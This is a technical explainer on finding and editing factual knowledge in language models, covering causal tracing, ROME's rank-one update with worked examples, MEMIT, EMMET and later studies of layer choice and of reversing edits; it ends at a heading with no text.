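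This supports the idea that the lookup happens at the end of the subject's name, but Geva and colleagues place it in lower layers than Meng and colleagues did and give attention a larger role. In about 70% of the predictions, attention heads in the upper layers extracted the answer from the subject's state, and the weights of these heads often encode a mapping from subjects to attributes. Some of a model's information about the Space Needle may therefore be stored in attention weights, which ROME doesn't edit. The balance also differs between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that recall in Qwen-based models depends more on attention than on feed-forward layers.

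The second claim is therefore only partly right. Feed-forward layers at the subject's last token do supply facts about the subject, but many layers contribute, and other weights select the right fact from the mixture.

### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by applying ROME to GPT-2 XL at many combinations of layer and token and scoring the results. Edits worked best when they took the key from the last token of the subject, and at this token both generalisation and specificity peaked in the middle layers. Generalisation was highest at layer 18, next to the centre of the feed-forward peak in the traces. Keys from earlier or later tokens gave edits that generalised poorly, affected other subjects, or both. When the team edited attention weights in late layers instead, the model repeated the new object but did not generalise.

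The match is impressive, but it compares two averages. Tracing could point to the right layer on average and still be useless for any particular fact. Hase and colleagues examined individual facts, with GPT-J as the model. They started from about a tenth of CounterFact and kept 652 facts that the model gets right, so that there was knowledge to locate. For each fact they traced windows of five feed-forward layers and expressed the effect at each layer as a fraction of the total effect, IE / TE, taking the token with the largest effect. They then edited the same fact at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and at eight other layers from the first to the 28th and last, starting each time from the original model. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score:

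rewrite score = (P_after(o*) − P_before(o*)) / (1 − P_before(o*))

A score of 1 means that the edit raised the probability of the new object to 100%. If it helps to edit where a fact is stored, facts with a strong trace at layer 6 should be the easiest to edit there. The correlation between trace strength and edit score was −0.13, so these facts were slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. For many facts the trace peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range of layers 4 to 9 that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet edits inside that range succeeded.

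Hase and colleagues then used regression to explain the variance in rewrite scores. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of it, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points to what the choice of layer explained.

The 94.7% needs some care, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variance is presumably the gap between the last layer and the others. An edit at the subject's last token is unlikely to succeed in the final layer, since no later attention layer can carry the change to the end of the prompt. At the other layers nearly every edit succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to predict. For paraphrases, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in scores, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added just 2.4 points.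 For prompts about neighbouring subjects, the layer explained 1.1% and tracing added 0.5 points. Tracing therefore predicts these scores poorly too, although the layer is no longer a strong predictor either.

The result also held with zsRE, GPT-2 XL, wider tracing windows, and traces taken only at the last subject token. It held again when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting feed-forward outputs to zero instead of restoring them. For the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance only from 92.7% to 92.9%. This counts against the objection that most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of them.

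Inserting a false fact may be the wrong task, since overwriting a memory may not require finding it. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems, some of them closer to what tracing does. They repeated the analysis with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five adjacent layers, with a limit on how far each weight could move. The table gives the share of variance in rewrite scores that the layer explains, before and after adding the tracing effect.

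| Problem | Goal of the edit | ROME | Fine-tuning, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Produce a false object | 94.7% → 94.8% | 77.5% → 77.7% |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer that the model gave in the corrupted run | 29.4% → 31.0% | 75.1% → 75.2% |
| Fact erasure | Make the right object unlikely | 85.7% → 85.8% | 69.8% → 70.0% |
| Fact amplification | Make the right object still more likely | 88.0% → 88.0% | 42.4% → 43.6% |
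| Fact forcing | Produce the right object although noise corrupts the subject | 42.2% → 42.5% | 63.4% → 66.6% |

Even erasure, where knowing the location should help most, showed almost no relation. The clearest relation appeared in fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input and target as causal tracing. There tracing added 3.2 points for five-layer fine-tuning and 2.7 for one-layer fine-tuning, but under one point for ROME and MEMIT. Hase and colleagues attribute this relation to the noisy input, because the other problems vary the target and the direction of the change without producing a similar effect. The exception has little practical value, since people don't need a model to answer questions about a subject obscured by noise.

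Their explanation is based on how each layer adds to the hidden state. If several layers have contributed "Seattle" to the state at the end of "Space Needle", a large enough contribution of "Paris" from any one other layer can outweigh them. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues similarly conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. If that conjecture is right, a trace shows where training happened to put a fact, but an editor doesn't need to put the replacement there.

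It remains unclear how interchangeable layers are. Both teams cite the same 2021 study of BERT by Zhao and colleagues, *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, but one cites it for the finding that layers can be swapped with little effect, and the other for the point that arbitrary swaps do great damage. The two readings may be compatible if neighbouring layers are easier to swap than distant ones.

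Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, and the sweep by Meng and colleagues shows that the choice of token matters a great deal for ROME. Neither group checked fact by fact whether the trace also predicts the best token, which would be worth knowing for subjects like "Mitsubishi Electric". But the third claim fails for choosing a layer, because the trace of an individual fact gives almost no information about which layer to edit.

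### Successful edits as evidence of location

Researchers often take a successful edit as a sign that they have found where a behaviour resides. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, built a case in which this inference seems safe but is wrong. They studied truthfulness rather than a single fact, and edited attention heads rather than feed-forward layers. They tested Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

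Wang and Veitch began with inference-time intervention, a method by Li and colleagues. It trains a simple classifier on the output of each attention head to tell true answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers, and adds a fixed vector to their outputs while the model generates text. Wang and Veitch compared these heads with 16 random selections of 16 heads. Intervening on the located heads worked clearly better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and intervening on random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this is strong evidence that truthfulness is localized in the selected heads.

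However, the same activations had determined both which heads to edit and how. A head with a poor classifier also gets a poor vector, so it may fail because of the edit and not its location. To rule this out, Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit at any set of heads. They trained rank-one changes to the attention output matrices on pairs of true and false answers, restricting the changes to the chosen heads. Editing the located heads worked about as well as training the matrices without that restriction, but editing random heads often worked just as well.

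Sixteen heads might give an optimiser enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so they repeated the search with single heads. Of 24 heads picked at random, five each did as well alone as the unrestricted training, and none of the five had an accurate classifier. If one can control a behaviour from any of several unrelated places, it does not have a single location in any useful sense.

The numbers do not carry over to ROME, because truthfulness may well be easier to influence from many places in a model than a fact about where one building is. But the same reasoning applies to it. A successful edit supports a claim about where a fact is located in the model only if equally well-designed edits fail elsewhere. ROME passes this test for the token, since edits with keys from other tokens did worse. It does much less well for the layer, since the rewrite score in GPT-J was above 96% at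 almost every layer.

### One layer for most facts

If traces do not help to choose a layer for each fact, an editor can use one layer for all of them. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much accuracy this loses. They edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B with R-ROME, a variant of ROME, on five test sets. For every fact, they tried all the layers and noted which gave the best rewrite accuracy, here the share of the new answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly. They report that a large majority of facts do best at the same layer or the same few layers. A "golden layer" is their term for a fixed layer that does about as well for a whole test set as choosing the best layer for each fact.

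On CounterFact, the best fixed layer in GPT-2 XL reached 98.7%, compared with 100% when the layer was chosen separately for each fact. In LLaMA2-7B, the figures were 99.95% and 100%. Of the 15 combinations of model and test set, five showed no statistically significant difference, and most of the others showed a small one. The exception is WikiBio, where edits insert long statements from biographies. The fixed layer reached 82.6% in GPT-2 XL and 85.4% in Gemma3-12B, compared with 89.0% and 93.0% for the separate choices. Even these gaps overstate what an editor could gain by choosing a layer for each fact, because the comparison selects the best layer after trying them all.

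Most facts share a best layer, but this does not mean that they are all stored there. When an edit succeeds completely at many layers, those layers tie for best, so it is easy to find one that most facts share. Such ties are expected if an edit can override the stored fact from almost any layer. They may also explain why the best layer for Gemma3-12B is 35 on CounterFact but between 13 and 19 on the other four test sets. For GPT-2 XL the range is narrower, from 15 to 19, and includes layer 18, which Meng and colleagues chose. The exact choice matters little, because when Datta and colleagues selected the layer on one test set and used it on another, rewrite accuracy averaged only 1.8 percentage points lower than with a layer selected on a sample of the second set.

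The best layer to edit also depends on which score is used. For GPT-2 XL, specificity was highest at layer 47, the last one, on all five test sets. This is probably because edits there have little effect, intended or unintended.

Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues propose a shortcut that needs no trial edits. For each layer L, they compute two gradients with respect to its weights, one for the loss on the old answer and one for the loss on the new answer, and take their dot product:

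score_L = Σ ∇_L loss(old answer) · ∇_L loss(new answer)

The sum runs over a small sample of edit requests. They discard layers with extreme values and edit the remaining layer with the highest score. They reason that a high score requires large gradients, and that a small change to the weights is enough to make the new answer more likely where its gradient is large. They compare this rule with the layer that causal tracing selects on average, and with the mean result for three random layers. The table shows an overall score on zsRE, which is the average of the rescaled scores for efficacy, generalisation, specificity and the ability to answer related questions.

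| Model | Random layers | Causal tracing | Gradient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.711 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.782 |

Causal tracing picks layers better than random choice in all three models, so its average peak does contain some information about where edits work, even though the traces of single facts do not. Gradients do somewhat better than tracing, though only slightly in the two older models. They are also much faster. In GPT-2 XL, the gradient rule was about 30 to 60 times as fast as trying every layer, while tracing was sometimes no faster than trying every layer.

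## Writing one fact with a rank-one update

Once the editor has chosen a layer, ROME writes a fact in three steps. It computes the key k* that represents the subject, finds the value v* that W should return for that key, and changes W so that it returns exactly this value. Meng and colleagues edit layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, where W is a 1,600 by 6,400 matrix with over ten million entries. The change to W is a rank-one matrix, meaning that it is the product of one column vector and one row vector, so 8,000 numbers describe it completely.

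### The key

The vector that enters W at the end of "Space Needle" cannot depend on what follows the name, but it does depend on what comes before. "Visitors to the Space Needle" and "In 1962, the Space Needle" give somewhat different vectors, and ROME therefore averages over N random openings:

k* = (1/N) Σ_j k(x_j + s)

Here s is the subject, x_j is a short opening that the model generates at random, and k(x_j + s) is the vector that enters W at the subject's last token. The main text of the ROME paper gives the number of openings as 50, each two to ten tokens long, while its appendix gives 20, half of them five tokens long and half ten. The exact number makes little difference, since ROME's harmonic mean on CounterFact was 89.2 with either 20 or 60 openings. It fell to 86.1 with none.

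### The value

The second step looks for an output that would make the model answer "Paris". The weights stay as they are. ROME overwrites the layer's output at the end of the subject's name with a trial vector z, lets the rest of the model run, and measures how far the result is from what the editor wants:

L(z) = (1/N) Σ_j −log P_z(o* | x_j + p) + λ · KL( P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′) )

P_z is the model's probability distribution with z in place, and P is its normal one. The first term is small when the new object is likely after the prompt p, here "The Space Needle is located in the city of", whichever random opening comes before it. The second term uses the prompt p′, which has the form "Space Needle is a". The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, so this term penalises any z that changes the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is.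 After the edit, the model's output should place the Space Needle in Paris but still describe it as a tower. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

No formula gives the best z, because z affects the answer through 29 more layers. ROME therefore uses gradient descent for at most 20 steps, stopping early if the loss falls to 0.05, and takes the result as v*. Since neither term of the loss can be negative, a loss of 0.05 means that "Paris" has a probability of at least about 95%. On average, GPT-2 XL gives much lower probabilities to facts that it gets right. No other step needs gradient descent, since finding the key takes a few ordinary runs of the model and the insertion is a closed-form calculation.

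The KL term does not always preserve the subject's identity. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that Microsoft had used Sonic Drift 2 for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office". Meng and colleagues call this "essence drift". After the same edit, the larger GPT-J's output still described Sonic Drift 2 as a game.

### The insertion

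The third step has to make W return v* for k* while changing as little as possible for every other key. Let K hold the keys that W already serves and V their values, with C = KKᵀ as before. Meng and colleagues assume that W is the least-squares memory for these pairs, which means that

WC = VKᵀ

They look for the matrix Ŵ that still fits the old pairs as closely as possible but returns the new value exactly:

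minimise ½‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

The standard tool for a problem with an exact condition is a Lagrangian. It subtracts the condition from the error, multiplied by an unknown vector Λ with one entry for each entry of v*:

½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk* − v*)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to Ŵ is zero:

ŴC − VKᵀ − Λk*ᵀ = 0

Replacing VKᵀ by WC leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ. Multiplying by C⁻¹ on the right, and using the fact that C is symmetric, gives the update:

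Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

To find Λ, put this back into the condition Ŵk* = v*. The result is Wk* + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = v*, and since (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* is a single number, one can divide by it:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator is the difference between what W should return for the subject and what it returns now. If W already gives the right value, the update is zero.

The update doesn't depend on the least-squares assumption about W. *CoRect* (2026) derives the same update by minimizing the average of ‖Ŵk − Wk‖² over the keys of ordinary text. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also derives ROME as the change that adds the least variance to the layer's output. In both derivations, the aim is only to preserve what W does now, whether or not W is a good memory. C can be a sum or an average, because any constant factor in C cancels between Λ and C⁻¹k*, so an estimate from a sample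 of text is enough. Meng and colleagues count every token in their Wikipedia sample, not only the names of subjects, because the new matrix will process every token of every text.

### What C⁻¹ does

For any other key k, the update changes the layer's output by

(Ŵ − W)k = f · (v* − Wk*), where f = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Every input therefore receives the same change, scaled by a factor f. This factor is 1 for k* itself, and should be close to 1 for a rephrased question about the Space Needle and close to 0 for one about the Pike Place Market. C⁻¹ makes f depend less on directions in which ordinary keys are large and more on directions in which they are usually small.

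An example with two dimensions makes this concrete. Suppose that W is the identity matrix, so that it returns each key unchanged, and that ordinary text uses the key (1, 0) four times for every use of (0, 1). Then C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The new key and value are

k* = (1, 1), v* = (1, 3)

At present W returns (1, 1) for this key, so the output must change by (0, 2). The remaining steps are:

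C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1)

(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = 1.25

Λ = (0, 2) / 1.25 = (0, 1.6)

Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ = [[0, 0], [0.4, 1.6]]

Adding this to the identity gives Ŵ = [[1, 0], [0.4, 2.6]], which returns (1, 3) for the new key, as required. The common key (1, 0) now gives (1, 0.4), a shift of 0.4, and the rare key (0, 1) gives (0, 2.6), a shift of 1.6.

Replacing C with the identity would make the update [[0, 0], [1, 1]]. The layer would still return (1, 3) for the new key, but its outputs for both old keys would shift by 1. We can compare the two updates by squaring each shift and multiplying it by how often the key occurs.

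| | Shift for (1, 0) | Shift for (0, 1) | Weighted squared damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With C | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4 × 0.16 + 1 × 2.56 = 3.2 |
| C ignored | 1 | 1 | 4 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 5 |

The saving comes at the expense of the rare key, which moves further than it would have without C. ROME protects a memory in proportion to how much ordinary text uses it, so facts about obscure subjects get less protection if their keys lie in seldom-used directions. In general the smallest possible damage is

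‖v* − Wk*‖² / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

which is 4 / 1.25 = 3.2 here. Edits are cheap when the required change is small and the subject's key is unusual.

The formula also shows how an edit can fail to generalise. If a rephrased prompt produces a key that differs from k* in the directions that C⁻¹ emphasises, f drops and the edit only partly takes effect. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that at higher layers, ROME still succeeds on the edited prompt but generalises markedly worse to rephrasings. The paper suggests that this may happen because the subject's key drifts between wordings. To test this, it compares the keys from 500 original and rephrased prompts at layers 5 to 25 of GPT-J, and concludes that ROME is sensitive to such drift.

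### The results in 2022

Meng and colleagues made 7,500 separate CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL with ROME and competing methods. All the scores below use the comparison rule, not the top-prediction rule. MEND is a learned editor. Its developers trained it on general Wikipedia text, and Meng and colleagues trained a second version on CounterFact.

| Method (GPT-2 XL, CounterFact) | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
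|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning, limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning learned the new fact but also changed many answers about neighbouring subjects, so specificity fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. In GPT-J, its specificity was only 10.3%. MEND missed about a third of the paraphrases and also gave the new object as the answer for neighbouring subjects. Training it on CounterFact fixed the paraphrase problem but made the errors on neighbouring subjects far worse. Editing knowledge neurons raised efficacy only 6.5 points above that of the unedited model, though Dai and colleagues had designed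 the method for BERT, so GPT-2 XL may not be a fair test of it. ROME was the only method that did well on all three scores. Its specificity was 2.7 points below that of the unedited model, and on 2,000 records in GPT-J it scored 99.9% for efficacy, 99.1% for paraphrases and 78.9% for specificity.

The comparison rule doesn't measure how far the new object's probability exceeds the old one's. That margin averaged 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt but only 62.7 on its paraphrases.

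Text generated by the edited models shows the same contrasts. One edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's area of work to medicine. After ROME made this edit, GPT-2 XL described Curie as collaborating with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and as the inventor of the first vaccine. It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as the unedited model had. After MEND made the edit, the model placed Millikan in medicine too. The edit specified only Curie's field, and Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model makes up plausible details like the vaccine, which limits its value as a source of facts.

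Fifteen volunteers also ranked passages about 50 edited facts, written by the unedited GPT-2 XL, by the model after ROME and by the model after fine-tuning with limited weight changes. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than the fine-tuned model's, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. This loss of fluency did not show up in the automatic measure of repetition, on which ROME scored 621.9 and the fine-tuned model 621.4. These averages also do not show that some single edits do much greater harm and make the model collapse.

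Researchers still use ROME as a baseline. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes it in the same three steps. Cao and colleagues reran it on 120 CounterFact edits and reported 100% efficacy, 80% generalisation and 86% specificity for GPT-2 XL, and 100%, 81% and 91% for LLaMA2-7B. Their generalisation scores are lower than those reported in 2022, perhaps because they measure whether the model actually produces the new object.

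### Did W store the fact?

Efficacy provides almost no evidence that feed-forward layers store facts, although Meng and colleagues read ROME's success as confirmation that they do. The second step searches for an output v* that makes the model produce "Paris", and the third makes W return v*. The algebra works for any W, including a matrix of random numbers, so the edited prompt can fail only if the search finds no suitable v* or if the prompt's key is far from k*.

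Generalisation and specificity are better evidence, because the search for v* uses neither the paraphrases nor the neighbouring subjects. The edit carries over to 96.4% of paraphrases, which suggests that later layers use v* as information about the Space Needle and not only as a trigger for one sentence. However, the paraphrase test is easier than it sounds because, as Hase and colleagues note, CounterFact's paraphrases always keep the exact wording of the subject, so the key changes little. A one-directional edit also cannot reach rewordings that put the object first. The scores show that a middle layer can hold a new fact in a form the rest of the model can use, but not that the same layer held the old fact. The high rewrite scores at almost every layer of GPT-J further weaken the inference that it did.

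*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* suggests how ROME could work in a layer that has nothing to do with the fact. In GPT-2 XL, W turns 6,400 numbers into 1,600, so a key can vary in at least 4,800 independent directions without changing the output. Keys for different subjects also differ in these directions, but W discards these differences. A rank-one update can turn them into a new output, creating a path from the subject to the answer that did not exist before.

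To test this, the paper approximated ROME edits with changes to the vector that enters W, and found a close match in layers 20 to 35. When it removed the part of each change in the directions W ignores, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. This suggests that the edits depend heavily on information the original layer never used. The range starts just above ROME's usual layer 18, so the result may not hold there to the same degree. In a separate task, choosing between two names in a sentence, the paper replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction that controlled the answer. The paper does not object to this in an editing tool, which is supposed to change the model, but calls it an illusion to conclude from ROME's success that the edited layer stores the fact.

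The edit also looks unlike what training put into the matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) split edited matrices into rank-one pieces, ordered by size. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with ROME's update (1 means the same direction), so the update seems to be larger than any rank-one piece of the original W. The match was weaker in Llama 3 and Qwen models. Removing the largest pieces undid the edits and often restored the model's original answers.

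Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a single mask that reverses many edits by setting the same 10% of the weights in GPT-2 XL's edited matrix to zero. On ROME edits not used in training, the mask made the old object more likely than the new one in 82% of cases, and the top prediction matched the unedited model's in 77%. The test facts involved the same ten relations as the training facts, so the mask may work less well on other relations.

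Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME suppresses the old fact instead of overwriting it. The edited models gave the new object an average probability of 87%, compared with 4.5% for the true object in the original model. The mask appears to work by stopping later attention layers from attending too much to this strong signal. Cao and colleagues also found that attention in the middle and late layers contributes most to promoting the new object. Since ROME only adds to W, the recovered answer could come from other layers or from what remains of the original matrix, so the experiment does not show where the old fact was stored. It does show that the new value doesn't simply replace the old one.

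Another problem is that the objective rewards the model for producing "Paris" but does little to discourage it from doing so when it should not. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, argue that this favours shortcuts from the subject's name to the new object. They tested nine later methods, including MEMIT, by adding "not" to the edited prompts. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CounterFact, MEMIT produced the new object after 98.2% of the normal prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. On a second set of false facts, drawn from Wikipedia, the figures were 77.5% and 6.2%, so the failure is not universal. Language models also generally handle negation badly, so some of the errors may not be caused by editing.

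ROME probably has the same weakness because of how it chooses its key, though it was not among the nine. "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle is not in" give identical keys at the end of the name, because the model has not yet reached the word "not". W therefore returns v* in both cases, and only the later layers can distinguish the two sentences.

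## Writing thousands of facts across several layers

ROME requires W to return exactly v* for k*. Repeating this calculation for 10,000 facts would make each edit disturb the earlier ones. The alternative is to impose all 10,000 conditions at once, but a key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, so beyond 6,400 facts the conditions generally have no joint solution. Problems start earlier if some keys are similar, because exact recall then requires large weights, which also change the outputs for other inputs. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* gives both problems, conflicting solutions and severe damage, as the reason MEMIT gives up exactness. MEMIT accepts some error on the new facts and balances it against the error on the old ones.

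### The least-squares update

Let K₀ and V₀ hold the keys and values that W already serves, and K₁ and V₁ those of the new facts. MEMIT looks for the matrix Ŵ with the smallest total squared error on both:

‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the normal equations:

Ŵ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ

As with ROME, Meng and colleagues assume that W is the least-squares memory for the old pairs, so WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ. Writing Ŵ as W + Δ and subtracting this equation leaves

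Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ

The matrix R = V₁ − WK₁ has one column per fact, which is the difference between what W should return and what it returns now. With C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ, the update is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Nobody knows which keys the layer stored during training, so Meng and colleagues set C₀ = λC, where C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. In ROME any constant factor in C cancels, but here it matters. A sum over n keys is n times their average, so λ stands for the number of stored keys. For GPT-J they set λ = 15,000, which treats the layer as if it held 15,000 typical memories, each with the same weight as one new fact. Raising λ improved specificity and fluency but reduced efficacy and generalisation. The harmonic mean of the three main scores peaked at a λ of around 10,000.

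### What the balance does to a single fact

The vectors from the ROME example show the effect. There W is the identity, C₀ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, k* is (1, 1) and v* is (1, 3). The calculation now runs:

R = (0, 2)

C₀ + k*k*ᵀ = [[5, 1], [1, 2]]

k*ᵀ(C₀ + k*k*ᵀ)⁻¹ = (1/9, 4/9)

Δ = [[0, 0], [0.22, 0.89]]

For the new key the layer returns (1, 2.11), so the second coordinate moves from 1 to about 2.11 and stops short of 3. ROME's update was [[0, 0], [0.4, 1.6]], and MEMIT's is the same matrix at five ninths of the size. For one fact this pattern always holds, and the fraction written is

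s / (1 + s), where s = k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*

Here s is 1.25. For a batch, *MetaKE* (2026) gives the change that W actually makes as R S(I + S)⁻¹, where S = K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹K₁. Multiplying the example's C₀ by different values of λ shows the trade-off between writing new facts and preserving old ones. The damage is again the weighted squared shift of the two old keys.

| Weight λ on old memories | Second coordinate (target 3) | Damage to old keys |
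|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 2.11 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 2.85 | 2.74 |
| Towards 0 (ROME) | 3 | 3.20 |

The damage grows with the square of the fraction written, so the last part of an edit does the most harm. Going from 2.11 to 3 less than doubles the change but more than triples the damage. An incomplete write may still change the model's answer.

Over the text used to compute C, the average of kᵀC⁻¹k equals the number of entries in a key, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. At λ = 15,000, a typical key therefore has an s of about 1.1. By this rough estimate, one layer would write about half of the requested change. The share should be larger for the keys of rare subjects.

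The term K₁K₁ᵀ accounts for overlap among the new keys, and leaving part of it out can ruin the model. In *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 facts into Llama-3.1-8B in each of 12 languages. When they computed a separate MEMIT update for each language and added them up, accuracy was 0% in every language. They then included the keys of all languages in every K₁K₁ᵀ, which for a single layer makes the sum identical to one joint update. Accuracy, averaged over four kinds of question, rose to 66.4% in English and 55.2% in Chinese. A fact and its translation probably have similar keys, so adding the separate updates applied much the same change many times. Averaging the updates instead gave 46.2%, which fits this explanation.

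### One objective with two weights

Liu and colleagues put a weight on each half of the objective:

λ₁‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖²

Δ = λ₁RK₁ᵀ(λ₁K₁K₁ᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

Only the ratio of the weights matters. When both are finite, this is MEMIT. As λ₁ grows without limit, the edit must fit the new facts exactly, which gives ROME for one fact and EMMET for many. As λ₂ grows without limit, the edit can only make changes in directions that the old keys don't use, which is the idea behind null-space editing.

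Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, derived EMMET by solving ROME's problem with one Lagrange condition per fact:

Δ = R(K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC⁻¹

Gupta and colleagues hoped that EMMET's exact edits would do less harm to the rest of the model. But in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, EMMET and MEMIT scored almost the same in batches of up to 10,000 facts. At a batch size of 256, the two methods also lowered Llama-2-7B's scores on general language tests by similar amounts. Gupta and colleagues suggest that exactness helps little because the key is only an average over random openings.

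The algebra offers a simpler explanation. Inverting K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁ is numerically unstable, so Gupta and colleagues first add α = 0.1 to each diagonal entry. This brings back MEMIT's formula, with α in the place of λ:

R(K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁ + αI)⁻¹K₁ᵀC⁻¹ = RK₁ᵀ(αC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The experiments therefore compared two settings of one method. This also explains why EMMET needed a larger weight on old memories to reach its best score, because α multiplies that weight by 0.1. If the conditions were exact, the weight would cancel out. It is still unclear whether exact conditions would work for thousands of facts, but the matrix dimensions rule them out for 10,000 facts in one layer of GPT-2 XL.

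### Several facts about one subject

Least squares can't fit different values to the same key. The prompts "John Smith's father is" and "John Smith's doctoral advisor is" produce the same key at the end of the name, but the editor finds a different value for each. W can return only one vector for that key, so MEMIT writes a scaled-down average of the requested changes.

Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, measured the effect by comparing 100 facts about one person, John Smith, with 100 facts that had the same relations and objects but were each about a different person. In GPT-J, MEMIT's efficacy was 100% for the different people and 27% for John Smith. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the figures were 99% and 38%. Efficacy already dropped steeply with two facts about John Smith and fell below 50% at ten. Fine-tuning showed no such drop.

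To check that the keys were responsible, Dong and colleagues also used prompts such as "The name of the father of John Smith is", where the relation comes before the name and can affect the key. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average distance between keys was 10.5 with these prompts, 0 with the original wording and about 26 for different people, and efficacy increased with distance.

MEMIT-Merge searches for one value per subject that produces all of that subject's new objects. This is possible because later layers can extract different attributes from the same hidden state, depending on the rest of the prompt. Dong and colleagues report that MEMIT-Merge succeeds more than 90% of the time at batch sizes where MEMIT succeeds about half the time. With all 100 facts about John Smith, however, its success rate was only 51% in GPT-J and 71% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

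### Spreading the change over layers

A single layer can take a large batch of edits, but the limit varies by model. Gupta and colleagues applied MEMIT's update to one layer and could write up to 1,024 facts at once into GPT-2 XL, 4,096 into GPT-J and 256 into Llama-2-7B. For larger batches, spreading the edits over several layers helped in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J but not in Llama-2-7B.

Meng and colleagues chose layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, where freezing the feed-forward outputs reduced the effect of restored states the most. For each fact, MEMIT works as follows:

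1. At the last token of the subject, gradient descent finds a hidden state z for layer 8 that makes the model produce the new object after various random openings. ROME searches for the output of the feed-forward layer, whereas MEMIT searches for the whole hidden state. It also limits the length of the change to three quarters of the length of the original state.
2. MEMIT computes the keys at layer 3 and updates W there, aiming to close one sixth of the gap between z and the current state at layer 8.
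3. It runs the model again, because the new weights have changed the keys and states in later layers. At layer 4 it aims for a fifth of the remaining gap, and so on up to layer 8, which has to close all that is left.

In symbols, with L as the last layer, the change that layer l should make is

r_l = (z − h_L) / (L − l + 1)

If every layer made its full share of the change, each would close one sixth of the original gap. The method spreads the change across layers because models tend to stay more robust when each weight changes only a little. In Meng and colleagues' tests, editing more layers improved efficacy, generalisation and specificity, while editing a range of late layers worked considerably worse.

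### Ten thousand edits in 2022

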